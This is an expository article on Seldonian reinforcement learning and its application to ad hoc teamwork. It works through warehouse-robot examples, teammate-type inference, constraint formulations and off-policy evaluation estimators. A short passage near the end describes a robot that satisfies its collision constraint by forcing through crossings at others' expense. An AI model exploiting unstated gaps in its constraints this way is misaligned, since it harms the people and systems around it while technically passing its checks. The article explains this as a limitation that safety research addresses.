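# Seldonian reinforcement learning and its use in ad hoc teamwork

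## Learning from recorded data and working with unfamiliar teammates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn a policy, or way of acting. A Seldonian algorithm is a learning algorithm that limits the chance of returning a policy that breaks a stated safety constraint. The user picks the limit. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposed the idea for machine learning in general, with reinforcement learning as one of its worked cases. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with others that it does not control and has never practised with.

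Zorzi and colleagues describe a warehouse where several robots carry packages from the shelves to the loading area. The owner of one robot can program only that robot, perhaps because the others run proprietary software. Some of the other robots are conservative and slow down to avoid crashes, while others drive fast and recklessly to meet a delivery quota. The owner wants their robot to hurry near conservative robots and hold back near reckless ones.

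### The robot's task in mathematical form

The usual model for a task like this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment (where every robot is and what it carries), and a set of actions, such as moving forward, waiting or picking up a package. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't also depend on earlier history. After each action the robot receives a reward, say 1 for every package delivered and 0 otherwise.

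A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. At a crossing with another robot approaching, for instance, a policy might wait with probability 0.8 and go with probability 0.2. One run of the task from start to end, here an hour's shift, is an episode, and its number of steps L is the horizon. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted:

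$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{L-1} r_{L-1}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a package delivered ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 times as much as one delivered now. The policy and the warehouse both involve randomness, so the same policy produces different returns on different shifts, and researchers compare policies by their expected return.

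Most reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. This is fine in a simulator, but a real robot would collide with shelves many times before learning to avoid them. In offline learning, the learner cannot run trials and has only an ordered record of the states, actions and rewards from past episodes. In the setting of Zorzi and colleagues, it is also given the behaviour policy, which controlled the robot when the data was recorded. It must use this record to evaluate candidate policies that may never have controlled the robot.

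### Why a good return does not rule out collisions

Suppose the owner has two candidates, Cautious and Fast, and for simplicity does not discount. The figures below are invented and represent the true averages per episode, which the owner does not know.

| | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 20 | 24 |
| Collisions | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Expected return, no penalty | 20 | 24 |
| Expected return, penalty of 50 per collision | 19.75 | 21.5 |
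| Expected return, penalty of 100 per collision | 19.5 | 19 |

If the reward counts only packages, Fast wins, and it would still win with infinite data. The reward does not favour collisions, but speed increases both packages and collisions, and only packages count. Thomas and colleagues give a similar example from statistics, in which a straight-line fit predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. The applicants' group was not an input, and the training data contained both groups in equal numbers. The fit still overrated one group relative to the other by 0.67 on average, on a scale running roughly from −3 to 3. Thomas and colleagues calculated that more data would never remove the gap, because the line with the smallest squared error is not the line that treats the groups alike.

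The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for each collision. In the warehouse, Fast still comes out ahead with a penalty of 50 but not with a penalty of 100. The changeover is at about 89, which is Fast's 4 extra packages divided by its 0.045 extra collisions. But the owner needs both policies' collision rates to calculate that number, and an owner who had those would have little need for the penalty. Thomas and colleagues had the same problem when they added a penalty to the aptitude example. A penalty weight of about 4.9 reduced the average gap to 0.1. Half that weight left the gap well above 0.1, and double the weight made the predictions worse than necessary. They could find 4.9 only because they had invented the applicants and could generate as many as they liked.

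A cautious owner might set the penalty at 10,000. This would rule out Fast if the learner knew the true collision rates, but it has only estimates. Suppose the recorded data contain 20 episodes driven exactly as Fast would have driven them. The chance that all 20 passed without a collision is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If that happens, Fast's estimated collision rate is zero, and a penalty of any size has no effect on its estimated score. Fast then scores 24 and the alternative at most 20, so the learner chooses Fast. More data makes this error less likely, since the chance drops to about 5% with 60 such episodes, but the method has no step that checks whether there is enough data.

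Thomas and colleagues tested a standard reinforcement learning method in a simulation of insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes. The reward penalised low blood sugar, but the method still often returned dosing policies that made low blood sugar more common.

Penalties are defensible when a collision only dents a shelf. If the dent costs as much as 50 packages earn, then 50 is the right penalty and Fast is the better policy. This defense is much weaker when the robot might hit a person, and it doesn't address the 36%. A constraint at least lets the owner state the demand in familiar units, such as "no more than one collision in a hundred episodes", without knowing anything about either policy. Thomas and colleagues make roughly this case for using limits instead of penalty weights.

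### Teammates nobody has trained with

Other robots make all of this harder, because how often Fast crashes depends on which robots share the floor. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces research on agents working with strangers to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, by Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), formally defined the field. It opens with a cyclist badly hurt in a fall in a park abroad. The passers-by who rush over share no language and don't know who has a phone or knows first aid, but they have the same goal and must organize quickly. Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build a single agent that could work efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on tasks to which each of them can contribute. They expected such agents to be needed when rescue robots are sent to an earthquake from different places, and to work with old software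 that nobody can change any more.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) restates the problem as three assumptions. One is no prior coordination, which means the warehouse robots have not agreed who yields at crossings or trained together. The owner may still know something about the other robots from watching them or from someone who has worked with them.

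The agent also has no control over its teammates. It can influence what they do, but only in ways their policies already allow. For example, a robot that stops in an aisle makes the one behind it stop too. If a teammate can learn, the agent cannot change how that teammate learns.

The last assumption is that the teammates are collaborative. All of them pursue the common objective, and any private goals they have do not conflict with it. A reckless robot in the warehouse is still trying to get packages out of the door and does not intend to hit anyone. Researchers usually make a stronger assumption. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) observes that the vast majority of existing work gives the agent and its teammates the same reward function, which does not fit settings where people's goals only partly overlap.

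Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a whole team together. Mirsky and colleagues report that this often produces agents that work well with each other but poorly with new teammates.

If every teammate follows a fixed policy, the transition function can include their behaviour, and the problem is still a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker. But the transition function differs from one set of teammates to the next, and the robot does not know which set it is working with.

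### Working out what kind of teammate it is

The common way to handle unfamiliar teammates is to assume that each one's behaviour matches a type on a list, where a type is a policy that a teammate might be following. An expert can write the types by hand, or a program can learn them from data. The agent then watches its teammates act and updates its beliefs about their types, usually by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that type gives to the observed action and then rescales the results to sum to one.

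Suppose a conservative robot slows down at a crossing 90% of the time and a reckless one 20% of the time, and the owner's robot initially considers the other robot equally likely to be either type. After it sees the other robot slow down once, the probability that the other robot is conservative rises from 50% to 82%. If the other robot slows down again at the second crossing, the probability rises to 95%. If it then fails to slow down at the third, the probability falls to 72%.

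The best-known algorithm built on this idea is PLASTIC, short for Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation. *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, describes two versions of it. PLASTIC–Model learns a model of each past teammate's behaviour, works out which models best predict the current teammates, and plans its actions by simulating ahead with those models. PLASTIC–Policy is for tasks too complicated to simulate well. It learns one policy for each past team, and at every step it uses the policy for the past team most similar to the current one.

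Both versions of PLASTIC depart from Bayes' rule, which matters when the list of types is imperfect. Under Bayes' rule, if a model predicts that conservative robots always slow down, a single failure to slow down permanently sets that type's probability to zero, however accurate the model had been. PLASTIC instead defines a loss, 1 minus the probability the model gave to the observed action, and multiplies the model's weight by 1 − η × loss, where η is at most 0.5. One wrong prediction therefore removes at most half of a model's weight before rescaling. The drawback is that the agent takes longer to settle on the right type when that type is on the list.

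Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC–Model on a pursuit game in which four predators on a grid try to surround a randomly moving prey. In one preliminary test, on a 20 by 20 grid, the algorithm was given its teammates' behaviour and only had to plan around it. The team caught the prey about 15 times in 500 steps, compared with about 6 when the agent copied its teammates. With another kind of teammate, it caught the prey about 14 times, compared with about 3. Harder tests used more than 40 sets of predators written by students who had heard nothing about ad hoc teamwork, and the old and new teammates were still similar enough for PLASTIC to adapt quickly. In all of these experiments, the teammates could react to the agent's moves but did not learn over time.

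*Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) presents GPAT, a more recent method that avoids this guessing. GPAT also starts with a library of policies, each learned alongside a different team. At every step, for each combination of an available action and a policy in the library, it estimates the value of taking that action and then following that policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so it can switch from one policy to another in the middle of an episode.

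The values measure only the agent's own contribution, which is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have earned if the agent had acted at random. Otherwise, the agent would keep expecting its new teammate to act like the old one.

In a foraging game with red, orange and yellow objects, Nigam and colleagues paired the agent with a teammate who collected yellow ones. One policy in the library collected orange and yellow objects, and the other collected red and yellow. GPAT combined them and scored 7.76, close to the 8.09 of an agent trained with that teammate. The best single policy in the library scored 6.44, which is the most PLASTIC could have scored even if it had guessed the teammate's type perfectly. In another test, the teammate left the yellow objects to the agent, but no policy in the library collected them. GPAT scored 5.64 and the best single policy scored 6.24.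 GPAT's selection rule provably does at least as well as every policy in the library when only the reward changes between tasks, but new teammates change the transition function, so the proof no longer applies.

### Constraints, and the name Seldonian

All these results count captures, objects collected or points scored. Research on ad hoc teamwork has measured performance this way since 2010, when Stone and colleagues proposed a test that replaces one member of a competent team with the agent under study and adds up the team's scores over many tasks. Current work refines this measure but still relies on returns. For example, *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark, includes a method called ROTATE that keeps generating teammates with whom the agent's return falls far below the best return anyone could get with that teammate. Zorzi and colleagues mention some recent guarantees of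 robustness and worst-case performance, but they found that current leading methods consider only returns and no explicit constraints such as avoiding collisions.

In *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2019), Alkoby, Rath and Stone wrote that nobody had examined whether these methods keep agents from socially unacceptable actions on the way to the goal. They proposed a separate channel through which human teammates could mark an action as unacceptable even if it worked, and a filter that would block such actions in future. They reported no experiments and gave no estimate of how often the filter might fail.

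In the warehouse, a robot that has seen a colleague slow down twice is 95% sure that the colleague is conservative. If the robot is built to maximise expected return, it will speed up, because the 5% chance that it is wrong about the colleague only slightly lowers that return.

Seldonian algorithms put an explicit limit on the chance of going wrong. Thomas and colleagues named them after Hari Seldon, the central figure of Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. Asimov's robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids harming a human, and the laws make no allowance for probability. According to Thomas and colleagues, Seldon lives in a universe where those laws failed to control the machines well enough, and he solves a problem that would probably have required probabilistic constraints. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an overview for general readers, explains that such constraints are necessary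 because an algorithm that needed certainty before acting could never act.

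## What a Seldonian algorithm promises

Most machine learning algorithms look for the solution with the highest score. If Θ is the set of policies under consideration and f(θ) is the expected return of policy θ, the goal is

$$\arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta} f(\theta)$$

The owner of the warehouse robot can influence the result only by changing f, for example with a collision penalty, or by removing policies from Θ, which requires knowing beforehand which ones collide too often. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), the journal version of their 2017 paper, instead wrote down a goal for the person who designs the algorithm:

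$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

They call this a Seldonian optimization problem. Here a is an algorithm, 𝒜 is the set of algorithms the designer will consider, and f now measures how useful an algorithm is. D is all the recorded data, and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns for that data. Each g is a safety constraint, positive for an unacceptable policy and zero or negative for an acceptable one. If the owner tolerates a collision in at most one episode in a hundred, g(θ) is the collision rate of policy θ minus 0.01. The failure limit δ is the largest allowed probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy.

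Finding the best such algorithm is usually intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, even if a more useful one exists. Some earlier reinforcement learning methods guaranteed, with high probability, that a new policy would not earn a lower return than the old one. Thomas and colleagues treat these methods as Seldonian or nearly so, but limited to a single constraint function g that the user cannot change.

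### What the probability ranges over

The data D are the only source of randomness in the constraint. Each policy's g is fixed. Fast, the policy from the earlier example, collides in 5% of episodes, so its g is 0.04 and it is unacceptable. But the algorithm might have returned a different policy if it had been given data recorded in a different month, because the episodes would have been different. If the algorithm makes random choices, Thomas and colleagues count its random numbers as part of D.

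If a thousand identical warehouses each recorded their own 500 episodes and ran the same Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05, on average at most 50 of them would get an unacceptable policy. The guarantee limits the algorithm's average failure rate across data sets, and an owner with a single data set cannot tell whether their policy is one of the unacceptable ones.

The constraint g can itself contain a probability. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies tumours, where g is at most zero if the network calls a malignant tumour benign no more than 0.1% of the time. In the warehouse, the 0.01 limits how often the robot collides, and δ limits how often the algorithm returns a policy that breaks the 0.01 limit. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 gives the owner more confidence that the robot will stay within the 1% collision limit, but it doesn't lower that limit.

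Each constraint also has its own failure limit. If the owner adds a constraint on blocking aisles and sets both limits to 0.05, the chance that the returned policy breaks at least one constraint could be as high as 10%. An owner who wants both constraints to hold with 95% probability can combine them into one, for instance by taking the larger of the two g values.

### Two simpler formulations that fail

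Putting the probability on each policy would not give the algorithm a usable rule. Let S be the set of acceptable policies, and suppose the algorithm must choose the best θ for which Pr(θ ∈ S) is at least 0.95. A given policy either is in S or is not, so this probability is always 0 or 1. The rule therefore reduces to choosing the best policy in S, but nobody knows which policies are in S.

The other formulation replaces this probability with a belief. The algorithm uses the data to calculate, for each candidate separately, how confident it can be that the candidate is acceptable. It then picks the highest-scoring candidate with at least 95% confidence. Suppose there are ten candidates, all unacceptable, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is

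$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The algorithm returns an unacceptable policy 40% of the time, even though each check has an error rate of only 5%. If the errors never coincide, the figure is 50%. Thomas and colleagues give the general worst case as δ times the number of candidates, up to a maximum of 1, so at δ = 0.05 failure is certain in the worst case with twenty candidates. The real figure is often lower, because similar policies judged from the same data tend to pass or fail together. A designer cannot rely on a lower figure without knowing how often the errors coincide.

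Adding some acceptable candidates may not help much. Reckless policies tend to deliver more packages, so a reckless policy that passes by luck will probably outscore the careful ones. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, connect this to the "optimizer's curse", in which the option that looks best is likely to be one whose estimate was too favourable, even if every estimate is right on average.

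A Bayesian approach avoids this problem. If the 95% is a posterior probability calculated from a correct prior, choosing among the candidates does no harm, because whichever one the algorithm picks is acceptable with at least 95% probability, averaged over the situations the prior describes. But the owner would need a correct prior over collision rates, whereas Seldonian algorithms do not require knowledge of the distribution of the data, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

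The Seldonian formulation puts the constraint on a(D), the policy the algorithm returns, so any errors from choosing among candidates count against δ. A designer can satisfy the constraint, for example, by dividing δ among the candidates or by testing only one candidate on held-out data.

### No Solution Found

Sometimes the data do not justify confidence in any candidate policy. An algorithm that had to return one anyway could not keep its failure rate within δ, so Thomas and colleagues also let it return No Solution Found. The designer adds this output to Θ and defines g(No Solution Found) to be at most zero, so it counts as acceptable.

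This definition makes most sense when some policy is already in use. In the simulated insulin experiment, the constraint compares a new policy θ with the current policy θ₀:

$$g(\theta) = \mathbf{E}[r'(H) \mid \theta_0] - \mathbf{E}[r'(H) \mid \theta]$$

H is the record of one episode, and r′(H) could be −1 if something undesirable happened in it and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm finds no solution, the patient stays on θ₀, for which g is exactly zero. The warehouse owner's limit of one collision in a hundred episodes is absolute, not relative to the current policy. The robot's current policy might collide in three episodes out of a hundred, and it would keep doing so after No Solution Found, even though the algorithm had met its constraint. Chittepu and colleagues, who apply the framework to language models, likewise assume that No Solution Found is safe and leave the practitioner to decide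 whether to go back to a base model. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable when there is no existing policy and someone must decide now.

No Solution Found is also the right output for an impossible request. In the résumé example, the two groups' true aptitudes differ by 2 points on average. A user might require the average prediction and the average error to each be nearly the same for both groups. No predictor can meet both requirements, so a Seldonian algorithm should return No Solution Found with high probability, however much data it has.

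An algorithm that always returns No Solution Found satisfies every constraint. Thomas and colleagues accept that it is trivially Seldonian and rely on the objective f to give it a low score. A prospective user therefore needs to know the solution rate (how often the algorithm returns a policy) as well as δ.

The solution rate also affects how much a returned policy can be trusted. Suppose that, with a month of data, an algorithm finds no solution 90% of the time, returns an acceptable policy 6% of the time and returns an unacceptable one 4% of the time. Its failure rate of 4% is within a limit of 5%, but 40% of the policies it returns are unacceptable. If every candidate is unacceptable, as in the example with ten of them, every policy the algorithm returns is unacceptable too. Setting δ = 0.05 therefore does not guarantee a 95% chance that a returned policy is acceptable.

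### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian

To check g, an algorithm needs an upper bound on an average that it can only estimate. Hoeffding's inequality provides one for independent measurements with any distribution, if they lie in a known range. Student's t-test usually gives a much tighter bound, but it assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is rarely exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee depends on a reasonable but false assumption like this one.

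The difference can be large. Suppose the algorithm is considering only Fast and again has 20 recorded episodes of it, which have a 36% chance of containing no collision. If there was no collision, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 still allows a collision rate of up to 27%, far above the owner's 1% limit, so the algorithm finds no solution. The t-test instead adds a margin proportional to the spread of the sample. Twenty zeros have no spread, so the upper bound is zero and Fast passes. With the t-test, the algorithm therefore fails at least 36% of the time, despite a nominal limit of 5%.

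Rare events and small samples are the worst case for the t-test. It does better with hundreds of episodes and a measure that varies in each of them, such as average blood sugar. And Hoeffding's inequality is expensive. Cautious collides in 0.5% of episodes, and confirming that this is below 1% would typically take about 60,000 episodes, or nearly seven years of continuous one-hour shifts. The t-test would need about 540. (Exact bounds for simple yes-or-no counts also need far fewer than 60,000, but they do not apply to most other measures.)

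Thomas and colleagues defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a practical compromise and note that t-tests are common even in high-risk medical research. They ask researchers to state the false assumptions openly. They also reject calling such an algorithm Seldonian "for problems where the averages are normal" when real averages are only roughly normal. By that standard, the main algorithm of Chittepu and colleagues is quasi-Seldonian because its final check is a t-test, though they also show how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead.

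### Moving the work from user to designer

Thomas and colleagues think a doctor or a warehouse owner, who may know little statistics, can't be expected to work out the right penalty or set of policies. In their framework, the designer writes down the optimization problem, provides an interface for defining g, and builds an algorithm that works for any g the interface accepts. The user then chooses g and δ.

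The interface should not require users to know what causes the behaviour they want to avoid. UMass Amherst describes one interface in which the user looks through logs and labels those where something undesirable happened. A warehouse owner could do this with recorded shifts. In another interface, the user types a formula such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which requires the false negative rates for men and women to differ by at most ten percentage points.

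Seldonian algorithms are harder to design because they must work for constraints that nobody has written yet. The Seldonian regression algorithms also need considerably more computation than ordinary least squares, which Thomas and colleagues say could be a concern with very large data sets. The user still has to choose a sensible threshold, supply enough data and have a fallback.

### Penalties

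Fixed penalties are easier to use than these methods and are sometimes the better choice. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) opposes them for non-negotiable requirements but recommends considering them for soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold. For diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues would use both a penalty and a constraint. They would penalize long-term high insulin levels, which do some harm that an algorithm can reasonably trade against better blood sugar control. They put dangerously low blood sugar in a constraint because it is much worse.

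Penalties also have a mathematical justification. In convex problems, where a solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, the right penalty weight makes the best constrained solution also a best penalised solution. Reinforcement learning problems are generally not convex, but *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves a similar result. If some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the right weights make the best penalised score equal to the best return achievable within the constraints.

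However, equal scores do not guarantee the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region but must leave the base after one step. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at each step, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each region and a third at the base.

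Suppose that a step at the base earns a reward of 1 and a step in either region earns w. If w is below 1, the robot does best by spending half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If w is above 1, it does best by never going back to the base, so it never reaches the other region. If w is 1, every step earns the same, and a robot that stays in one region forever earns as much as one that does the job properly. Giving the regions different rewards just makes the robot ignore one of them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the weights change while the robot operates.

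Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. They then tried a Lagrangian method, which raises the weight while the constraint is violated and lowers it when the constraint is met with room to spare. This method requires choosing a step size instead of a weight, and 15 of the same 20 values, used as step sizes, gave averages within a percentage point of the target. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good weight.

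### Constrained Markov decision processes

Lagrangian methods are a common way to solve constrained Markov decision processes, which add a cost and a limit to the ordinary kind. In the most popular version, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \xi$$

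where π is a policy, V_r is its expected return, V_c is its expected total cost, and ξ is the limit. For the warehouse, the cost could be 1 per collision and ξ could be 0.01.

This is the better formulation when the transition function is known or an accurate simulator is available. The algorithm can then calculate V_c, or estimate it to any precision, and a confidence bound would only make the policy more cautious than necessary. But with only 20 recorded episodes, the formulation does not specify how sure the algorithm must be that V_c is below the limit, and an algorithm that treats its estimate as the true V_c can miss Fast's collisions, just as a penalty can. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue strongly for constraints, concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

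The two approaches combine easily, since V_c − ξ can serve as g. Zorzi and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Satija and colleagues that does this offline. It returns a policy with statistical guarantees that, on every objective considered, the policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. The method of Chittepu and colleagues similarly builds on Safe RLHF, an earlier way of training language models to be helpful while keeping the expected harmfulness of their answers below a limit. It keeps that kind of constraint, makes it deliberately pessimistic during training, and adds a final test on separate data.

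### Chance constraints

Chance constraints look most like the Seldonian formula:

$$\Pr\big(g(\theta, W) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

But here θ is a fixed policy, and the randomness is in W, the situation the robot will face, such as which other robots are on the floor today. "At least 99% of shifts pass without a collision" is a chance constraint, and Fast fails it because only 95% of its shifts do. If the distribution of W is known, this is arguably the kind of constraint the owner wants most, because it applies to the policy that will run and doesn't depend on whether last month's data were typical. The probability can still be hard to compute. Wachi and colleagues report that most methods for limiting the probability of ever entering an unsafe state use approximations or extra assumptions. One method replaces that probability with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is always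 at least as large.

The owner usually does not know the distribution of W. Scenario methods use samples instead, but they also have restrictions. For example, the method in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) requires constraints that are convex in the quantity being chosen. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues knew of no scenario method that could handle their résumé example.

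Working from samples introduces a second probability. The method in *SMC-ES* (2026) is designed to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of a run breaking a safety constraint or earning less than a declared minimum is at most ε. A Seldonian algorithm gives the same guarantee if g is that probability minus ε. The methods then differ in practice in which constraints they can handle and how they get their samples.

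Prinster and colleagues instead guarantee a limit on the expected loss averaged over data sets. Suppose the limit is a 1% collision rate and δ = 0.05. A method whose policy never collides for 90% of data sets and collides 10% of the time for the rest would meet the average limit exactly but break the Seldonian constraint. A method whose policy always collides for 4% of data sets and never collides for the rest would satisfy the Seldonian constraint but have an average collision rate of 4%, because δ limits how often the algorithm fails, but not how badly. Their method can also make an existing policy safer by blending it with a known safe one, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only certify the policy it returns.

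### What the framework leaves out

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, or prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to force its way through crossings because the other robots always brake in time. It would deliver many packages and rarely collide, so it would satisfy the owner's constraint while slowing down the rest of the warehouse.

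Something like this happened in the insulin simulation. The constraint covered low blood sugar, and the policies the algorithm returned often increased the time spent with high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues could add a constraint on high blood sugar only because they had thought to measure it.

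## The statistics of judging an untried policy, and the data they require

Once the owner has decided what to measure, the algorithm has to estimate it for policies that have never driven the robot. In the earlier examples, the recorded episodes happened to show exactly how Fast would drive. Normally the episodes come from a different policy, and judging a candidate from them is called off-policy evaluation.

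Scoring good behaviour is easier here than scoring bad behaviour. Let h be the desirability score of an episode, for example 1 if there is no collision and 0 otherwise. A policy is acceptable if its expected score is at least a threshold d, which is 0.99 for the owner's limit of one collision in a hundred episodes. This is the same constraint as before, with g = d − h, but the algorithm now needs a lower bound on the expected score.

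### Reweighting recorded episodes

Under a policy π, the probability of an episode H with states s and actions a is

$$\Pr(H \mid \pi) = \Pr(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The owner knows π but not the starting probabilities or the transition function, which describe the warehouse. Both are the same whichever policy is driving. If we divide the episode's probability under the candidate π_c by its probability under the behaviour policy π_b, the unknown factors therefore cancel:

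$$\rho(H) = \frac{\Pr(H \mid \pi_c)}{\Pr(H \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \frac{\pi_c(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This ratio is the importance weight. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded score by its weight and averages the results. The average is unbiased, meaning that over many possible data sets it is right on average:

$$\mathbf{E}[\rho(H)\,h(H) \mid \pi_b] = \sum_H \Pr(H \mid \pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(H \mid \pi_c)}{\Pr(H \mid \pi_b)}\,h(H) = \sum_H \Pr(H \mid \pi_c)\,h(H) = \mathbf{E}[h(H) \mid \pi_c]$$

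The argument needs no model of the warehouse. It also works if the robot has only partial observations, as long as both policies choose their actions from those observations. The other robots' action probabilities cancel too if their policies stay the same.

It does need the right denominators, which are the probabilities the behaviour policy gave to the recorded actions. A robot can log these as it acts, but nobody can observe them directly in a human driver. The behaviour policy must also give some probability to every action the candidate might take. Suppose the candidate uses a shortcut in 30% of its episodes and the behaviour policy never uses it. The sum above then leaves out those episodes, so even a flawless candidate scores only about 0.7.

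*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that when scores cannot be negative, a gap like this can only bias the estimate downward. A lower bound therefore remains valid, and the candidate fails for lack of evidence. If the owner had counted collisions instead, the estimate would have left out every collision on the shortcut.

### Two crossings, three estimates

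Suppose an episode consists of two crossings. The robot earns one point each time it goes and nothing each time it waits. The behaviour policy goes with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.9, so the candidate's true expected total is 1.8. Each recorded "go" has a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each "wait" has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. An episode in which the robot went twice has a weight of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. It earned 2 points, so its importance sampling estimate is 3.24 × 2 = 6.48.

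Much of this exaggeration is unnecessary. The point earned at the first crossing cannot depend on what the robot does at the second, so there is no reason to multiply it by the second ratio. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward r only by the ratios up to that step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\, r_t$$

Here ρ_{0:t} is the product of the ratios from the start through step t. Leaving out the later ratios introduces no bias, because each averages exactly 1 whatever came before it.

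The doubly robust estimator also uses a model of the task. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to sequences of decisions from problems with a single decision. The model supplies a prediction Q̂(s, a) of the total still to come if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the candidate. V̂(s) is the average of Q̂ over the candidate's actions. The estimate is worked out backwards from the end of the episode, where it is zero:

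$$\mathrm{DR}_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma\,\mathrm{DR}_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

The model makes a prediction, and the importance weight multiplies only the model's error. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote this as a single sum, which makes it easier to see why a bad model does no lasting damage:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t\big(\rho_{0:t}\, r_t - \rho_{0:t}\,\hat Q(s_t, a_t) + \rho_{0:t-1}\,\hat V(s_t)\big)$$

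The first term is per-decision importance sampling. The other two cancel on average, even if the model is inaccurate, because reweighting Q̂ from the behaviour policy's actions to the candidate's gives V̂.

Suppose the model wrongly believes that going earns 0.8 points. It predicts 0.72 points at each crossing and 1.44 in total. For the episode with two "go" actions, the estimate at the second crossing is 0.72 + 1.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.08. At the first it is 1.44 + 1.8 × (1 + 1.08 − 1.52) = 2.45, where 1.52 is what the model predicted for going at the first crossing. The four possible episodes are equally likely in the recorded data:

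| Recorded episode | Weight | Importance sampling | Per-decision | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, go | 3.24 | 6.48 | 5.04 | 2.45 |
| Go, wait | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Wait, go | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| Wait, wait | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Average | 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Standard deviation | | 2.71 | 1.99 | 0.40 |

All three methods are right on average, even though the model's own estimate is off by 0.36. But the number of episodes needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the doubly robust estimator needs about a forty-fifth as many as plain importance sampling. It would lose this advantage with a worse model. If the model predicted that going earns 3 points, the estimator's average would still be 1.80, but its standard deviation would be 3.98 and its value in the first row would be −4.68.

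The name "doubly robust" refers to having two chances of a good estimate, one from correct weights and one from an accurate model. For the estimate to stay unbiased, the algorithm has to fit the model on different episodes from those it averages over. To avoid wasting data, Jiang and Li suggest splitting the episodes in half, using each half to fit the model for the other, and averaging the two results. This works for a single best estimate but is awkward for a confidence bound, because the two halves' estimates are no longer independent of each other.

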